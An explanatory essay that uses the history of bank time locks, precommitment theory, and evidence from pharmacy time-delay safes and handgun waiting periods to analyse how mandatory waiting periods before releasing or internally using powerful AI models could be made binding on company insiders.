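# Time Locks as a Model for Waiting Periods Before Powerful AI Is Released or Used

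## What is a time lock, and why did banks want a lock that shut out their own staff?

A time lock is a clock mechanism on the inside of a safe or vault door that keeps the door locked until a preset time. Unlike an ordinary lock, it shuts out even people who have the key or combination, including the president of the bank. American banks adopted time locks in the 1870s and still fit them to large vaults.

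That second property makes the device a possible model for governing artificial intelligence (AI). A government or a company could impose a waiting period on a powerful AI model. This is a fixed minimum time that must pass, whatever happens in the meantime, before anyone may, for example, release the model to the public or use it to help build its successor. The people best placed to cut the wait short are insiders, meaning anyone with authority or access within the organisation that the delay is meant to bind, including its leaders. Banks faced much the same problem with their own staff a century and a half ago.

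### Robbers turn from the lock to the cashier

By the late 1860s the combination lock had made the vault door a poor target. A dial with 100 numbers and four tumblers (rotating wheels that must line up for the lock to open) allows 100 million settings. At one try a minute, a burglar would need 190 years to get through them, according to *Banks and Burglars* (*Lake Wakatip Mail*, 1938). The older method, forging keys, no longer worked. So robbers watched to see which official set the combination at the end of the day, followed him home and broke in after midnight. In a short history of the time lock in *Yale Lock Manuf'g Co. and Others v. Norwich Nat. Bank* (1881), a patent suit, Judge Shipman of the Circuit Court, D. Connecticut, dated the first of these "masked burglaries" to 1866.

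Moffett's *True Detective Stories* (1897) describes a robbery from the archives of the Pinkerton detective agency. About midnight on January 25, 1876, five masked men entered the house of John Whittelsey, cashier of the Northampton National Bank in Massachusetts, and tied up everyone in it. Whittelsey gave them a false combination for the vault, but when one of the robbers wrote it down and asked him to repeat it, he could not. They beat him for three hours, and toward four in the morning he gave up the keys and the true combination. The gang used them to open the vault, whose lock was working properly, and took money and securities worth an estimated $1.25 million.

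Some people with inside knowledge helped robbers without being beaten. The same gang had an accomplice named Evans, a salesman for a prominent safe company who was living beyond his means. For $50,000, he agreed to find a way past a lock that kept the gang out of a bank vault in Elmira, New York.

One remedy was dual control, which requires two people to act together to open the door. James Sargent, a lockmaker in Rochester, New York, patented a version in 1868. The Hagley Museum, which holds the patent model, quotes his reasoning that if two people hold the combinations of two different locks, nobody can open the vault until they meet. The mechanism could also be set so that either lock alone would open the door, in case the other stopped working.

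Dual control protects well against a single dishonest or frightened employee, but less well against a gang. Sargent conceded in a later patent, which Shipman quoted at length, that robbers could take all the holders of the combinations to the bank and force them to open every lock. Two employees who collude can also open the vault at any hour. Both weaknesses exist because the staff, acting together, can still open the door at night. A time lock removes that ability until morning, so neither threatening nor bribing the staff will open the door before then.

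### Forty years from invention to acceptance

Time locks existed long before banks wanted them, as early as 1831 according to *Invention & Technology*'s *The Glory Of American Locks*. J. Y. Savage received the first American patent for one in October 1847, as Judge Lowell noted in *Yale Lock Manuf'g Co. and Others v. Berkshire Nat. Bank and Another* (1883). Francis Pye showed another at a New York fair in 1851 but apparently never sold one. In 1858 the Milford Bank in Massachusetts installed Amos Holbrook's lock, which had two independent 72-hour clocks, and used it for eight years. Fewer than a dozen of Holbrook's locks were made, according to the collector's essay *A brief history of the time lock industry*.

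Bankers disliked a lock that kept out their own people as well as burglars. Shipman explained that they also had a practical objection. The early time lock was the only lock on its door, so when the clock released the bolts in the morning, anybody could open the door, and the owner had to be there. A bank could put the time lock on an outer door and a combination lock on an inner one, but two vault doors were expensive.

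Sargent's lock overcame the practical objection, and robberies overcame the other. He built it in 1873 from lock parts and two kitchen clocks, and on May 26, 1874 he fitted it himself to the vault of the First National Bank in Morrison, Illinois, where it stayed in service for nearly forty years. *The origins of the S&G time lock*, by the dealer Safeguard Safes, gives this account and calls it the first time lock installed on a bank vault door, though Holbrook's lock at Milford makes that doubtful. Sargent's was the first to succeed commercially. In 1874 banks paid his firm, Sargent & Greenleaf, about $400 for one, which could be as much as the safe it went into, plus about $10 for a yearly inspection. A failed robbery at Great Barrington, Massachusetts, in 1875 helped the lock's reputation, but eight months later the Northampton gang still found a vault that could be opened at night with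 only a combination.

Sargent's addition was mostly an arrangement. He put a time lock and a combination lock on the same bolts, each working independently, so that the door would open only when both had released. At night, the time lock kept the door shut even if a robber forced the combination out of someone who knew it. By day, after the time lock had released, the combination lock guarded the door. Shipman thought this deserved a patent. Two years later, Lowell accepted Shipman's findings of fact but disagreed about the law. He reasoned that anyone who finds one lock inadequate adds another, and nobody can own that. The Supreme Court eventually found against Sargent's patent too.

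### How the mechanism works

A vault door has several heavy bolts joined to a common bar, so that one handle moves them all. Locksmiths call this the boltwork. Each lock on the door holds it shut indirectly, by pushing a small bolt of its own into the path of the boltwork, which cannot slide back until all of these small bolts are out of the way. James Sargent's patent *Improvement in time-locks* (1875) sets out the sequence for a door with one combination lock and one time lock.

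1. With the door open, a bank officer puts a key on the winding stem and turns the clock's dial back from zero to the number of hours the vault should stay shut. A bank that closes at five on Saturday afternoon and opens at nine on Monday morning needs 40. Turning the dial back also winds the mainspring, so nobody can set the lock and forget to wind it.

2. The officer raises the time lock's bolt until a catch holds it. Sargent made this bolt in two parts joined by a spring, which lets the boltwork stay drawn back while the door is still open.

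3. The officer shuts the door and throws the boltwork. The spring then turns the inner part of the time lock's bolt into the way, and the boltwork can no longer retract. The officer locks the combination lock as well.

4. The dial runs forward toward zero. When it gets there, a pin on the dial strikes a lever, the lever releases the catch, and the time lock's bolt turns out of the way. A second pin stops the clock.

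5. The combination lock still holds the door. The officer dials the combination, draws back the boltwork and opens the vault.

The lock that banks bought differed a little from this drawing. According to the collector's page *Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester, New York*, no example of the 1875 design has turned up, and the firm's production models let the blocking piece drop under its own weight instead of relying on a spring. Gravity does not wear out as a spring can, and the page credits much of the firm's success to this simpler design.

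The time lock is mounted on the inner face of the door and needs no connection to the outside. A combination lock needs a spindle running through the steel from the dial to the tumblers, and a burglar can hammer on the spindle or punch the whole lock out of position. Sargent's specification, which Justice Blatchford reprinted in *Yale Lock Manufacturing Co. v. Berkshire National Bank* (1890), states that the door has no hole through which anyone could work the time lock mechanically. Some earlier makers had built the clock into the combination lock, so a blow to the dial could defeat both. When the two locks are separate, wrecking the combination lock gets a burglar no closer to the clock. He can still attack the door itself, and burglars soon did, with dynamite. The bank officer who set the time lock at five o'clock has no better means of getting in at midnight than a burglar has.

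At one minute to five, by contrast, that officer could do as he pleased. The lock restricts people only once the door is shut, and whoever sets the clock chooses how long the wait will be. In an 1876 patent, Emory Stockwell pointed out that the employee who wound the clock each day could also reach the dials, and could change the opening hour by accident or by fraud. He proposed a locked cover over the dials with small holes for the winding key, so that one person could wind the lock but only another, who kept the key to the cover, could change its hours. Shipman thought the cover too obvious to patent. Not every lock offered this protection, either. On Sargent & Greenleaf's most common type, the operator had to open the case every time to set the drop bolt by hand, which left the dials within reach.

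Sargent's lock also depended on someone remembering to set it each evening, because its clock stopped at zero and stayed there until an officer turned the dial back. The clock in Samuel Little's 1874 patent ran continuously and moved the obstruction in and out of the boltwork at fixed hours each day, and an extra device kept the vault locked throughout every seventh day. So the wait was the default, and someone had to act to avoid it.

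### Time-delay locks

A time lock doesn't protect a vault during business hours, when staff need to get into it. By the 1910s robbers had moved to daylight hold-ups, and Herbert Stockwell patented a device to counter them in *Time-lock attachment* (1915). A fine wire pressed on the balance wheel of an ordinary time lock and kept its clock from running. The first slight movement of the bolts toward opening pulled the wire away and started the clock. In his example, the safe would open half an hour later.

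This is a time-delay lock, which starts a short countdown when someone begins the proper opening procedure and opens only after the countdown ends. In modern electronic versions, entering the correct code starts the countdown, and some require the code again when it ends. Stockwell meant the device for a bank's reserve funds, with the day's working cash kept outside on the counter. The cashier could truthfully tell a robber that the safe would take half an hour to open, and the robber would then have to leave or wait while customers walked in and staff sent for help. A customer who lawfully needed the reserve would wait the same half hour, which Stockwell considered no great inconvenience.

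A time lock starts counting when the door closes, and no request made during the night affects it. A time-delay lock starts counting when someone tries to open it, so a person willing to wait can open it at any hour of any day. It does not stop a determined insider who is alone in the building all weekend. It depends on somebody else noticing the attempt and intervening during the delay. A time lock depends less on such a person because it stays shut for the whole night or weekend whether or not anyone is watching.

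### Lockouts

The opposite danger is a lockout, in which the clock stops before it reaches zero and the vault stays shut. The bank can't reach the stopped clock any more than a burglar could. So Sargent fitted two movements (the clockwork units that measure the time), each with its own dial and pin, and arranged the lever so that either pin could release the bolt. If one movement stopped, the other would still open the lock. Lowell observed that the second movement had no other purpose. From 1889 Sargent & Greenleaf sold locks with three movements, and later with four.

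The arithmetic behind this is attractive. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each movement fails once in 1,000 closings and that the failures have nothing to do with one another. With three movements, all of them fail on the same closing with probability

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000,

or once in a billion. For a bank that closes its vault 300 times a year, one movement means a lockout every three years or so, two mean one in about 3,300 years, and three mean one in about 3.3 million years.

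The weak step is the claim that the movements fail independently. All three sit in one case on one door, and the same technician cleans them on the same day, with oil from the same bottle. Suppose that thickened oil or a cold vault stops all three together once in 100,000 closings. The chance of a lockout is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the earlier figure, and among a thousand such banks about three a year would be locked out. Adding more movements would not help. The bank would have to remove the shared cause, by using better oil or servicing the movements at different times.

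Cold was probably the lesser worry in practice. A time lock sits indoors on a massive piece of steel that changes temperature slowly, and Sargent & Greenleaf did without the temperature-compensated balance wheels that good watches had. But the firm ran into a shared fault almost at once. Its first locks of 1874 had dials marked up to 48 hours, and the springs were too weak to run that long. Both movements in a lock had the same kind of spring, so if a bank used the full range, both could have failed on the same weekend. The firm sent a circular warning the few banks concerned to wind no further than 46 hours, and replaced the dials at their next annual service.

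*A brief history of the time lock industry* says that nobody has ever documented a lockout of a properly maintained mechanical time lock with two or more movements. That record is impressive, but it excludes failures caused by poor maintenance, such as dirty oil. A companion page on the firm's four-movement Model K, also titled *Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester, New York*, attributes lockouts in the 1890s to user errors, such as setting a lock when only one of its movements was working, which left no backup. Electronic time locks did worse. Makers tried them in the 1970s, but lockouts from dead batteries and failed components ended the attempt, at least for large vaults.

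Each extra movement makes a lockout less likely but also makes it more likely that the wait will end too soon, a risk the lockout figures leave out. Any one movement can release the time lock, so a single movement that runs fast or is set too low ends the wait early. If an officer sets two dials to 40 hours and the third to 14 by mistake, the time lock releases at seven on Sunday morning. If each movement has a one in 1,000 chance of releasing early, the chance that at least one of three does so is close to three in 1,000. Lockmakers sensibly accepted this risk, since the combination lock still secured the door.

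When a lockout occurs, the bank calls the manufacturer, whose specialists have to get through the door or its locks by skill or by force, which can be slow. The Northampton robbers broke the dials off the vault on their way out, and the bank had to send to New York for an expert. The door came open about twenty hours after the attack began. Time-lock makers sold a policy that covered the costs of a lockout, for $5 a year in the 1880s. The *Lake Wakatip Mail* article reasoned that if specialists can open a jammed vault, a burglar might acquire the same skill.

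A few makers sold cheaper locks with a single movement and added an override, a way to end the delay early, in case the movement failed. Lewis Lillie's lock of 1877 had a ratchet and worm gear for opening the door if its only timer failed, according to the collector's page *Lewis Lillie Model 1*. In 1879 Kook and Hall patented a mechanism that could disconnect the clock from the lock at any time, whether the clock was running or stopped. According to the Hagley Museum's *Patent Model* entry, a clock that was still running would reconnect itself before anyone could work the combination. Anyone who learned to use a release that worked on a running clock could get around the time lock, so Kook and Hall tried to build one that would help only when the clock had stopped. Sargent & Greenleaf and Yale, the two largest makers, preferred to fit a second movement, and most of the market favored that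 approach.

### What the lock would guard in an AI company

When a time lock is applied to AI, the thing locked up is a trained model, which consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A checkpoint can itself run as a model, so a company may put one to use before training has finished. The clock on a vault starts when the door shuts, but for a model someone has to decide which checkpoint starts it.

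A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A frontier model may be unremarkable a year later, even though its weights are unchanged.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company that built it, before or without public release. Employees might have it write software or run experiments for the next model. Public release makes the model available to people outside the company. Often the company keeps the weights on computers it controls and lets customers send requests to them, so it can later withdraw the model. It can also publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download it, and the company cannot recall the copies. A rule that delays only public release, of either kind, leaves the company free to use the model itself from the first day.

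## What makes a delay binding on the people who set it?

A bank that bought a time lock gave up the power to open its own vault at night. In the 1950s, economists studied why anyone would pay to have fewer choices and found two reasons. A person may want protection from someone else who will try to force a decision, or from a decision he will later want to make and then regret. A delay can serve either purpose, but it needs different properties for each.

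### Resisting other people

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and conflict, worked out the first reason in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up an option, provided that he cannot take it back and the other side knows this. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale has to accept that price.

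If the seller never hears of the bet, the buyer has bound himself for nothing. The seller may also undo the bet by offering the third person a small sum to cancel it. Schelling observed that contracts of this kind mostly move the bargaining to someone else, so they help only if that person is hard to reach or has little reason to give way.

Threats follow the same logic, because nobody gains by threatening a person who has already lost the power to comply. In a footnote, Schelling listed some devices that work this way, including the time lock on a bank vault and the numbered traffic ticket that a police officer cannot erase. Once the officer has written down the license number, the driver has nothing to gain by threatening him. Some trucks carried signs stating that the driver did not control the alarm and locks. In each case, the person has to give up the power, and let others know, before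 anyone makes the threat.

### Resisting one's own later wishes

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who makes the best plan he can today will still follow it later, even if nothing unexpected happens. Generally he will not. People discount the future, which means that they give less weight to gains and losses the further off they are. Strotz wrote the weight as a function λ(t − τ) of the distance between the date of an event, t, and the present date, τ. He proved that plans stay consistent only if the weight shrinks by the same proportion in every period, so that

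λ(t − τ) = k^(t − τ)

for some constant k. He supposed that most people instead give extra weight to whatever is close.

In an invented example, an AI company could release a model in March without finishing its safety tests, gaining 10 in March and losing 15 in April. It gives the current month a weight of 1, the next month 0.6 and the month after that 0.5. In February it values the early release as a gain of 6 and a loss of 7.5, so it plans to wait. In March it values the same release as a gain of 10 and a loss of 9, so it goes ahead, though it has learned nothing new. If the weights had been 1, 0.6 and 0.36, each 0.6 times the one before, the February values would have been 6 and 5.4. The company would then have planned the early release from the start and kept to that plan in March, though the plan might have been a bad one.

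Strotz described two ways of coping. One is precommitment, in which a person makes it impossible to change the plan later or attaches a penalty to doing so. He did this himself by taking his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. The other, which he called consistent planning, is to choose only among plans that one will actually follow. A company using this approach would not announce a 90-day wait if it knew it would give in after 30 days.

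The chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2009) lists delay as a standard precommitment device, along with removing an option or making it costlier. Delay should work especially well against anger or excitement, since emotions fade quickly. *Explaining social behavior* notes that public authorities use this by making people wait before certain important decisions, but people rarely impose such waits on themselves.

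A cashier wants a time lock to hold against robbers, and even a bluff helps him if they believe it. A person who sets a lock against his own temptation will want to get past it, and a bluff won't stop him because he knows how he set it. He also has the whole wait to look for a way around it. An AI company may need both kinds of protection, for instance from officials who demand early access to a model and from its own desire for revenue.

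### Can a group bind itself?

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the song of the Sirens, which lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. The social theorist Jon Elster built a theory of precommitment on this story in 1979 and extended it to democracies, citing independent central banks and regular elections as examples.

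Elster later took back much of his extension of self-binding to politics. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) credits this change to the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thought this too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view. He pointed out that Ulysses bound himself but also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears.

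Elster's *Ulises revisitado* gives the French constitution of 1791 as an example of one party binding another. The constitution forbade the king to bring troops within about 59 kilometers of the legislature without its consent, and the king had no part in making the rule. Similarly, a 51% majority that writes a rule into a constitution, so that repealing it takes 67%, binds the minority, and perhaps future majorities, more than itself. Elster did accept some real cases of self-binding, such as the Hungarian assembly that in 1989–90 created a court with power to strike down parliament's laws.

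His other doubt is about who enforces the delay. An individual can put an inheritance into a certificate that the bank will not cash for a year. A society has no outside enforcer like the bank, apart from international institutions with powers of enforcement, so its constitution can make a change difficult but not impossible. A company is better placed because it can make a contract with an outsider or be subject to a law, but if it relies only on its own policy, it has the same problem as a society. Seip's remark also suggests asking whether a waiting period proposed by AI executives binds them, or mainly their engineers and competitors.

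Ulysses needed sailors who would disobey his orders to untie him. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) quotes the philosopher Spinoza, who saw the same arrangement in kings who told their judges to refuse any royal command that broke the law. This works only as long as the king leaves those judges in place.

### Great Barrington and Northfield

Two bank robberies show the difference between what a time lock does and what robbers believe about it. The Berkshire Edge's *Part II*, a local history article, draws on a letter by Frederick Deland, cashier of the National Mahaiwe Bank in Great Barrington, Massachusetts. The bank fitted a Sargent & Greenleaf time lock on a Tuesday in May 1875. That Friday night, eight masked men broke into Deland's house. He told them about the lock, but the leader took the bank key and went to see for himself. An hour later he came back, agitated, and marched Deland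 to the vault. Deland released the ordinary lock, but the bolts still would not move. The leader tried them too, then gave up. On the walk home he asked why the bank had bought the time lock, laughed at the answer and conceded that it was pretty good.

The family fared worse than the bank. The gang tied them up, including Deland's father, who was already ill and died within a month, and took several bearer bonds from a desk. Deland complained to his uncle that the suffering had fallen on "the wrong parties". According to The Berkshire Edge, the robbers failed because they had not read a newspaper article describing the lock, though the February date it gives for that article is hard to reconcile with Deland's letter. The gang had spent weeks planning but evidently did not know about the lock. It protected the money as soon as it was set, but it could have protected the Delands only if the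 robbers had heard of it before they came.

In the bank raid at Northfield, Minnesota, on September 7, 1876, the time lock was only a claim. *Robber and Hero*, Huntington's 1895 account, relies on eyewitnesses and reports that three of the James-Younger gang entered the First National Bank at about two in the afternoon while the others held the street. Joseph Heywood, the acting cashier, told them that the safe had a time lock on and could not be opened. They called this a lie, struck him down with a revolver, cut his neck and fired a pistol close to his head. The safe was shut and its bolts were thrown, but nobody had turned the combination dial, so it was not locked. None of the robbers tried it. The townspeople armed themselves, and the gang fled under fire. The last man out of the bank shot Heywood dead.

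The robbers got $26.70 and left $15,000 behind, according to *Attack on Northfield National Bank*, a history page by the OCC, the federal regulator of national banks. The OCC also says they took Heywood at his word, but in Huntington's account they kept hurting him to make him open the safe. Perhaps they believed the safe was locked but not that Heywood couldn't unlock it.

The time lock at Great Barrington would have kept the door shut whatever the gang believed, and the leader could pull on the bolts himself, so Deland did not have to be convincing. Heywood's claim about a time lock was false, and any robber who tested it would have got the money. The claim was also harder to believe at two in the afternoon, when a bank's time lock has normally released. Two raids are too few to show that a real lock saves lives, and Huntington reports that Heywood's killer was drunk and made desperate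 by defeat, which may explain the murder better than anything to do with the safe. The comparison shows more clearly that a false claim cannot stop an insider, since Heywood's story would not have delayed him if he had been the thief.

### A test for when forcing pays

Even a real lock only delays a burglar, because one with good tools will eventually get through any door. Whether the delay holds depends on three durations.

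- R is the remaining wait, the time until the lock releases on its own.
- B is the forcing time, how long it takes to defeat the delay by brute means, such as drilling the door or rewriting a program.
- D is the response time, how long it takes for someone able to intervene to notice the attempt and stop it.

If B is longer than R, the door opens by itself before the burglar has finished, and he might as well have waited. If B is longer than D, somebody stops him. So forcing pays only if

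B < R and B < D.

The figures below are illustrative, although 20 hours is close to the time it took to open the Northampton vault after the robbery.

| Case | R | B | D | Does forcing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault overnight | 14 hours | 20 hours | Any | No, the door opens first |
| Vault over a weekend, with a guard | 60 hours | 20 hours | 8 hours | No, the guard comes first |
| Vault over a weekend, with no guard | 60 hours | 20 hours | 60 hours | Yes |
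| Software setting, with a daily check | 90 days | 10 minutes | 24 hours | Yes |
| Software setting, with an automatic block | 90 days | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | No |

Overnight, the steel is enough without a guard. Over a weekend, the bank needs a guard only for the first part, because R shrinks as the clock runs. If the vault closes at 9 p.m. on Friday and opens at 9 a.m. on Monday, less than 20 hours remain after 1 p.m. on Sunday, and a burglar who starts drilling then gains nothing.

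The software setting is open to attack for all but the last ten minutes of its 90 days. Extending the wait to a year would not help, because B is already far below R, and it would give insiders more to gain from breaking the delay. The company has to either make the setting much harder to change or detect and stop any change within minutes. An alert helps only if the person who receives it is able and willing to stop the change, and in a company that person may report to whoever is making it. If the insider can call off the response, D is effectively infinite.

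The test assumes that nobody can undo the act afterwards, which is true when a company publishes a model's weights. But internal deployment continues from day to day, so someone who discovers it after a week can still prevent most of the use, although by then the model may have done a week's work on its successor.

### What a binding delay needs

The theory and the robberies together suggest five conditions.

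1. Someone sets the delay before the temptation or threat arrives. The company in the example above would have to bind itself in February, because by March it no longer wants to.

2. Nobody holds a credential for early release. If a chief executive or a regulator can end the wait, anyone who wants it to end will put pressure on that person, as the seller did with the third party to the bet. Schelling imagined specialist firms that would hold such commitments and stay in business only by never renegotiating one.

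3. The clock is out of reach. The people whom the delay binds can neither move it forward nor decide when it started. For an AI model, that means someone else has to say which checkpoint starts the wait.

4. No second door leads to the same thing. The Great Barrington gang found bonds in a desk, and at Northfield $3,000 lay in a drawer that the robbers missed. A copy of the weights on another computer would be a second door for an AI model.

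5. Tampering is visible. Schelling borrowed an image from the journalist Walter Lippmann, the plate glass window of a jewelry store, which anyone can break but not without an uproar. The glass adds almost nothing to the forcing time. It shortens the response time.

A release code, a clock within reach or a second door can cut B from 20 hours to a few minutes, however thick the steel is. A delay that meets four of the conditions may therefore be no stronger than one that meets none.

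### Good reasons to open early

The main objection to a binding delay is that it also stops people who have a good reason to end it. Suppose that halfway through a 90-day wait, a company finds that its new model can repair a flaw in hospital software that criminals are already exploiting. Strotz thought people precommit less often than his own theory predicts because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities will come up, and they will give something up to keep their options open.

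In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) discusses a harder version from a film of *Moby Dick*, in which three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to seal the wound. Ahab understands exactly what is at stake and begs them to stop, yet nobody thinks they should have let him go. Schelling found that in most familiar cases people side with the earlier self who asked for help. But he did not fully trust this judgment, noting that he wrote about getting out of bed only when he was awake, so the self who would rather stay there had no say. With groups, the earlier and later selves may be different people. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks why a constitution ratified two centuries ago should have such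 power over people living now.

One reply is that a change of mood deserves less weight than a change in the facts. When Ulysses begged, he told the crew only things he had foreseen. Strotz was willing to trust a person's plans for dates a couple of years away, as long as that person knew the relevant facts. So an earlier decision should carry great weight when only the nearness of the reward has changed, but much less when something has happened that nobody considered. But an insider who wants to release a model can nearly always point to something new.

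Another reply is to allow an override but judge it by its mistakes. Suppose a good reason to open early arises in 5% of waits, and refusing then does 40 units of harm, an average of 2 per wait. In another 10%, insiders want to open for a bad reason, and opening would do 100 units of harm, an average of 10 per wait. A panel that approves nine in ten of the good requests prevents an average of 1.8 units of harm per wait. If it also approves one in ten of the bad requests, it causes 1 unit, so the panel is worth having. If pressure leads it to approve half of them, it causes 5, and a wait with no exceptions would be better. The case for an override therefore depends heavily on how reliably the panel refuses bad requests, which is easy to forget when considering the hospital example.

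The override can also have its own delay. In Norway, as Elster explains, one parliament must propose a constitutional amendment and a later one must adopt it. Such a wait may outlast a panic, and a sound reason for the override will usually still hold when the wait ends. However, a company that can cancel a 90-day wait on ten days' notice has bound itself for only ten days, and even that may be too long for the hospitals.

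Removing every exception carries a risk too. Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848, thought it safer to make orderly change easy, because people may break out of a constitution that binds them too tightly. Elster cites this as a warning against binding a society too strictly. If a waiting period has no lawful exit, people facing a real emergency have to break it, and later violators can cite them as a precedent.

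## How well have enforced waits worked outside AI, and how often are they waived?

Governments and regulators impose waits on pharmacists, gun buyers, merging companies and themselves. These waits differ in who can end them early and what that person has to show first. Researchers have measured the effects of pharmacy safes and handgun laws. For mergers and government procedure, the record consists mostly of waivers and violations.

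### Time-delay safes in pharmacies

During the opioid crisis, robbers in the United States and Canada began holding up pharmacies for oxycodone and similar drugs. Several Canadian provinces responded by requiring time-delay safes, a modern version of the lock Stockwell designed for bank reserves. In Ontario, the safe must stay shut for at least five minutes after someone enters the correct code. The Ontario College of Pharmacists, which regulates the profession, also requires a sign at every public entrance so that robbers learn of the delay before they come in (*Time-Delayed Safes*).

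Reported pharmacy robberies fell sharply around the time Alberta made time-delayed safes compulsory for existing pharmacies on July 1, 2022. The Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Safer pharmacies, safer communities* (2023) reports 89 robberies in Calgary in 2021, 58 in 2022 and three in 2023 up to late September. The timing in Calgary supports the regulator's case. The college's earlier article, *Time-delayed safes are working* (2023), puts only 14 of the 58 robberies in 2022 after the deadline, which leaves 44 in the first half of the year, about the same pace as in 2021. The timing in Edmonton is weaker evidence. Robberies there fell from 39 to 10, but none occurred after April, so the fall came before the deadline. Some pharmacies may have installed safes early, or something else may have caused the fall.

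The Alberta regulator also credits British Columbia's 2015 mandate with a 94% fall, which overstates the evidence. That figure is an estimate for the city of Vancouver alone, and adding more control variables to the model lowers it to 83%. Vancouver Island, where pharmacy robberies were already rare, had no detectable change. British Columbia's new bylaws also required security cameras, motion sensors and warning signs, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the safes. Existing pharmacies had three years to comply.

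Regulators tend to act when robberies are at a peak, and peaks often pass by themselves. Peel Regional Police's *Peel Police Crime Prevention Efforts Lead to Drop in Pharmacy Robberies* (2025) reports that pharmacy robberies in an area next to Toronto rose 234% in 2021 and 400% in 2022, then fell 59% in 2023 and 75% in 2024. For every 10 robberies in 2020, there were therefore about 167 in 2022 and 17 in 2024, which is still about 70% above the 2020 level.

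Indiana shows the same problem. The drugstore chain CVS put time-delay safes in 158 stores in the Indianapolis region in 2015 and told CBS News that robberies in that market fell 70% within a year. Statewide, the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) counted 168 armed pharmacy robberies in 2015 (*Federal Armed Robbery Reports of Controlled Substances*) and 78 in 2016 (*Armed Robbery Totals by State 2016*). But it also counted 78 in 2014 (*Armed Robbery Totals by State 2014*), so the drop only returned Indiana to its level before the spike. Robberies fell much further in 2017, and the U.S. Attorney's office credited its own prosecutions, according to Indiana Public Media's *Indiana On Track For Dramatic Drop In Pharmacy Robberies* (2017). By then, prosecutors had indicted 35 people over 62 robberies, and some stores had hired armed guards.

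Some robbers went elsewhere. The president of Indiana's pharmacy board said in the Indianapolis Business Journal (2016) that robbers were "going out to other places" as security around Indianapolis improved. Police said that suspects caught in nearby cities usually came from Indianapolis. A later story in the Journal described a robbery in Elwood, a small town about 40 miles away. State totals are a poor guide to such movements. Robberies in neighboring Ohio rose from 15 in 2015 to 42 in 2016, but there had been 36 in 2014, so the rise may not reflect displacement.

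Over a longer period, there is little sign that robbers simply changed methods. Armed robberies of pharmacies nationwide numbered 857 in 2015, while the DEA's *Robbery Totals by State 2023* lists 196 robberies of all kinds, 77% fewer. Burglaries, which happen when the pharmacy is closed, also fell, from 1,065 in the DEA's *Federal Burglary Reports of Controlled Substances* for 2015 to 872 in its *Burglary Totals by State 2023*. Safes probably contributed, but the spread of illicit fentanyl, which gave drug dealers another source of supply, may have too. Robbers may also have turned to other kinds of shop. In Ontario's Waterloo region, pharmacy robberies fell 55% in 2024 while jewelry store robberies rose 80%, though only from five to nine (CTV News, 2025).

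When time-delay safes fail, the staff are often the cause. In all three Calgary robberies of 2023, someone had left the safe open. A pharmacist who opens the safe many times a day finds the delay a nuisance and is unlikely to be robbed. Ontario bans override codes, but the Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Ensuring Compliance with the Time-Delayed Safes Policy* lists pharmacies that used them, set the delay below five minutes or kept narcotics in drawers. Some managers had signed false declarations that they had a compliant safe. This casts some doubt on the announcement in Blue Line's *Time-delayed safes for securing narcotics now fully implemented in all community pharmacies* (2024) that all 4,900 or so Ontario pharmacies were reporting the use of safes. The College, which regulates pharmacies, found the false declarations because it investigates and makes unannounced visits. Its penalties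 were mild, consisting of remedial training, an oral caution or both.

### Handgun waiting periods

A handgun waiting period makes a buyer wait, typically two to seven days, between buying a gun and receiving it. The wait is meant to outlast anger or a suicidal impulse. Strotz's theory of changing preferences would suggest using delay this way. Neither the buyer nor the shop can waive the wait.

*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) studied American states between 1970 and 2014 using difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in states that adopted a wait with the change over the same years in states that did not. In an example with invented numbers, if gun homicides fell from 6 to 4.5 per 100,000 people in a state that adopted a wait and from 6 to 5.4 elsewhere, the rates would be 75% and 90% of their old levels. The estimated effect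 of the wait would be 75/90 = 0.83, a reduction of 17%.

With many states and years, the calculation becomes a regression:

ln(r) = α + λ + βW + γB + δX + error

Here r is the rate of gun homicide or suicide in one state in one year. W is 1 if the state had a waiting period and 0 if not, and β is the effect of the waiting period. B is the equivalent indicator for background checks, and X stands for other influences such as poverty and alcohol consumption. α accounts for permanent differences between states, and λ for nationwide changes that year.

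Gun homicides fell by about 17%, or 36 a year in an average state. Gun suicides fell by 7% to 11%. Killings by other means did not rise, so would-be murderers apparently did not switch weapons. The evidence on whether people switched to other methods of suicide was mixed.

A state that chooses to adopt a waiting period for guns may be changing in other ways too, so Luca and colleagues also studied a wait that the federal government imposed. The Brady Act required a five-day wait from February 1994 to November 1998, which was new for 19 states. They again estimated a 17% reduction in gun homicides, along with a 6% reduction in gun suicides. Luca and colleagues classified 16 states differently from an earlier analysis of the law by Ludwig and Cook, which had counted some states as newly affected when they already had waits or had chosen instant background checks.

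The homicide result held in every version of the model they tried, but the suicide result disappeared when they let each state follow its own long-run trend. They also acknowledged that they could not control for everything that varied between states over time, such as policing and drug use, which both changed a great deal in the 1990s. An effect of 17% is also large for a delay of a few days. It implies that about one gun homicide in six depends on somebody getting a handgun without a wait, which seems high given how many guns Americans already own.

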